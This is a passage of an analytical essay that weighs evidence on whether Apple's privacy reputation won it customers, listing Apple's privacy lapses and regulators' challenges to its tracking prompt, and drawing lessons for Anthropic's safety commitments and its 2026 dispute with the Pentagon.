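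Buyers' own explanations also suggest that privacy is not a main reason for choosing an iPhone. In the *Mobile Consumer Survey* (2025), commissioned by the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, 2,851 smartphone users gave their reasons for choosing their phone. iPhone owners most often named the brand (57%), the camera (50%), battery life (46%) and wanting a newer version of their previous phone (45%). "Brand" could include privacy, but only 16% of the people who chose that answer explained it by saying the brand was trustworthy or reliable. They make up about 8% of all the users surveyed, and some of them presumably meant that the phone was durable.

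For its *Smartphone Brand Loyalty Survey 2026* (2026), the phone trade-in company SellCell asked more than 5,000 Americans whether they would stay with their current brand and why. Trust (e.g. privacy and security) was the reason for 3.1% of loyal iPhone users and 2.9% of loyal Android users, a difference well within the margin of error. Respondents seem to have given only one reason each, so trust may have been a secondary reason for many more. That would give Apple an advantage only if it were much more common among iPhone users.

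SellCell's earlier surveys also make it possible to see whether Apple's customers became unusually loyal after the tracking prompt:

| Current phone | Planned to switch brand, 2021 | Planned to switch brand, 2026 | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 8.1% | 3.6% | 56% |
| Samsung | 26.0% | 9.9% | 62% |
| Google Pixel | 34.8% | 13.2% | 62% |

Switching fell slightly more at Samsung and Google, so something other than Apple's privacy campaign probably explains most of the change. The brand could have strengthened Apple's position before 2021, but the sales figures for that period are hard to interpret. iPhone unit sales fell about 8% in fiscal 2016, the year of the FBI dispute, because many people had bought Apple's first large-screen phones the year before. iPhone revenue rose 39% in fiscal 2021, but the first 5G iPhones went on sale six months before the prompt appeared.

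There is some evidence on the other side. GSMA's *Consumers in Focus* (2023), from the mobile industry's trade association, found that security was among the top three criteria for people in ten countries who planned to replace their phones. But security includes protection from thieves and hackers, which Android phones also offer. During Apple's widely publicized dispute with the FBI, Fortune (2016) reported on a poll of about 1,700 adults. A modest majority trusted Apple to protect their information from hackers, about as many as trusted most of the other large technology companies in the poll. Facebook did worse, at 39%. A reputation for handling data carelessly may hurt a company more than a reputation for handling it carefully helps.

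### Where Apple fell short

Apple's largest and most profitable concession on privacy was making Google the default search engine in Safari. Google paid Apple $20 billion for this in 2022, according to evidence from the antitrust case. That was about five times what Apple's own advertising business brought in. Apple describes Safari as "actually private" while accepting this money to send its users' searches to the world's largest advertising company. Many users would have chosen Google anyway, and Safari does block some of the tracking that Chrome allows. Still, by accepting the money, Apple passed up the chance to send a very costly signal of its commitment to privacy.

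Apple also gave way in China. Since 2018 a state-owned company has stored Chinese customers' iCloud data, and Apple keeps the encryption keys for that data in the country. Apple says it controls the keys and has to obey local law. The Chinese government can now seek the data through its own courts and police instead of American ones. Greater China supplied about a fifth of Apple's revenue in 2018, so resisting could have cost the company far more than defying the FBI did.

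In July 2019, months after the Las Vegas billboard, the *Guardian* reported that contractors who checked the quality of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. Siri had sometimes started recording by accident. Apple apologised and began asking users' permission before letting people listen to recordings. In January 2025 it agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $95 million (about nine hours of profit) to settle a lawsuit over accidental recordings.

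The plan to scan photos was a harder case, because Apple was trying to protect children. In August 2021 it announced software that would check photos being uploaded to iCloud against a database of known child abuse images. Privacy researchers objected that governments could order Apple to search for other pictures, much as Apple had warned in 2016 that the FBI's tool would not stay confined to one phone. Apple delayed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022, which dismayed child protection groups. Anthropic faced a similar choice in 2026, when it wanted to keep customers' data to catch attackers, and it also withdrew its plan after critics defended customers' privacy.

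European regulators have challenged the tracking prompt itself. Apple defines tracking as combining data from different companies, so its own ads, which use its own data, don't need the same permission. France fined Apple €150 million over the prompt in March 2025, and Italy fined it €98.6 million that December, according to PPC Land. Germany's competition authority found that Apple gave its own apps more favourable consent prompts than other developers' apps, Reuters reported in *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says* (2026). In October 2026 Poland also ordered changes, after finding that other publishers faced extra consent steps that Apple's ads didn't require (Warsaw Business Journal, *UOKiK intervenes in Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy*, 2026).

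The two fines together come to about one day of Apple's profit. The required changes may matter more, and users will bear some of the burden. In *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, Dachwitz (2026) expected the German decision to make prompts longer and more complicated. Regulators objected that Apple applied an easier standard to itself, which is close to what David Sacks alleges about Anthropic and AI regulation. They did not need to show that Apple was insincere about privacy. Apple had more power to favor itself than Anthropic does, because it owns the App Store and could impose the rule on its rivals directly, while Anthropic has to persuade a legislature first.

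None of these episodes visibly drove customers away, but leaving Apple is difficult. In the CMA's survey, 80% of iPhone users owned at least one other Apple device. Among those who had considered switching but stayed, half said their main reason was an obstacle, such as fear of losing photos. Customers could leave an AI lab that disappointed them more easily, since most of Anthropic's business customers also pay OpenAI.

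### From privacy to safety

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, several writers compared it with Apple. Big Technology's *Dario's Choice and Anthropic's Future* (2026) credited Apple's dispute with the FBI with building lasting trust in the company. It said Anthropic's refusal "could add a similar halo" to its brand, but noted that Anthropic faced penalties Apple never did. Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* made the same comparison but wrongly predicted that the government would force Anthropic to comply.

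The disputes ended differently partly because the agencies needed different things. The FBI wanted to open one phone and lost interest in Apple once it had another way in. The Pentagon wanted a continuing supply of AI, and because OpenAI was ready to provide it, officials could punish Anthropic as a warning to others. Apple's protection was also technical, while Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in a contract. Apple had designed the phone so that it could not simply read the contents itself, and the FBI's public struggle to get in showed potential customers that the protection worked.

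Apple's business model was another advantage. Apple made most of its money from devices and little from personal data, so protecting that data cost it far less than it would have cost Meta or Google. Anthropic's promise to keep ads out of Claude costs it little for the same reason. A promise to delay a dangerous model would cost a lab more, because the model is what it sells. Apple may now face a similar conflict between privacy and its products, because it needs good AI of its own. In January 2026 it announced that it would base a new version of Siri on Google's Gemini models, while still running it on Apple's devices and private servers. Some critics blame Apple's caution with data for its slow progress in AI, although weak management or late investment could explain it equally well.

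Buyers also have more evidence about privacy than about an AI lab's safeguards against catastrophe. An iPhone user sees the tracking prompt several times a year and can feel protected by it, but even this evidence can mislead. PPC Land reports that Reinhold Kesler, an economist in Düsseldorf, followed more than 580,000 iPhone apps. Among those still available in 2025, he found that the share disclosing that they collected data linked to a user's identity had risen from 10% to 24%. Some of that rise may come from developers filling in Apple's privacy labels for the first time, but apps launched after the prompt was introduced also disclosed such collection more often than older ones did. Users could therefore refuse one kind of tracking without seeing that another was growing.

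AI safety also differs from phone privacy in who benefits. Most of the gain from a private phone goes to its owner, yet that gain seems to have been a minor reason for buying iPhones. Suppose an AI safeguard prevents $40 of expected harm per customer, roughly the value of hiding a phone's identification number from 23 apps, but 99% of that harm would have fallen on strangers. A purely self-interested customer would pay 40 cents for it. Some customers do care about strangers, as buyers of fair-trade coffee show, and a company might pay to avoid blame for an accident. Even so, a lab that expects customers to pay for protection against catastrophe relies on a weaker motive than Apple did.

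Apple's rivals copied some of its protections. According to EMARKETER's *Google and Apple redefine AI trust as privacy becomes the new premium*, Google introduced a service for processing AI requests in the cloud that, like Apple's, is meant to hide users' data even from the company's own engineers. But Google did not make Android apps show a prompt like Apple's, and most Android phones still have a trackable identifier by default, UCLA Anderson Review notes. Google adopted the protection that helped it sell AI but not the one that threatened its advertising. If AI labs behave the same way, they will copy Anthropic's safety reports and security features long before they copy a delay in training.
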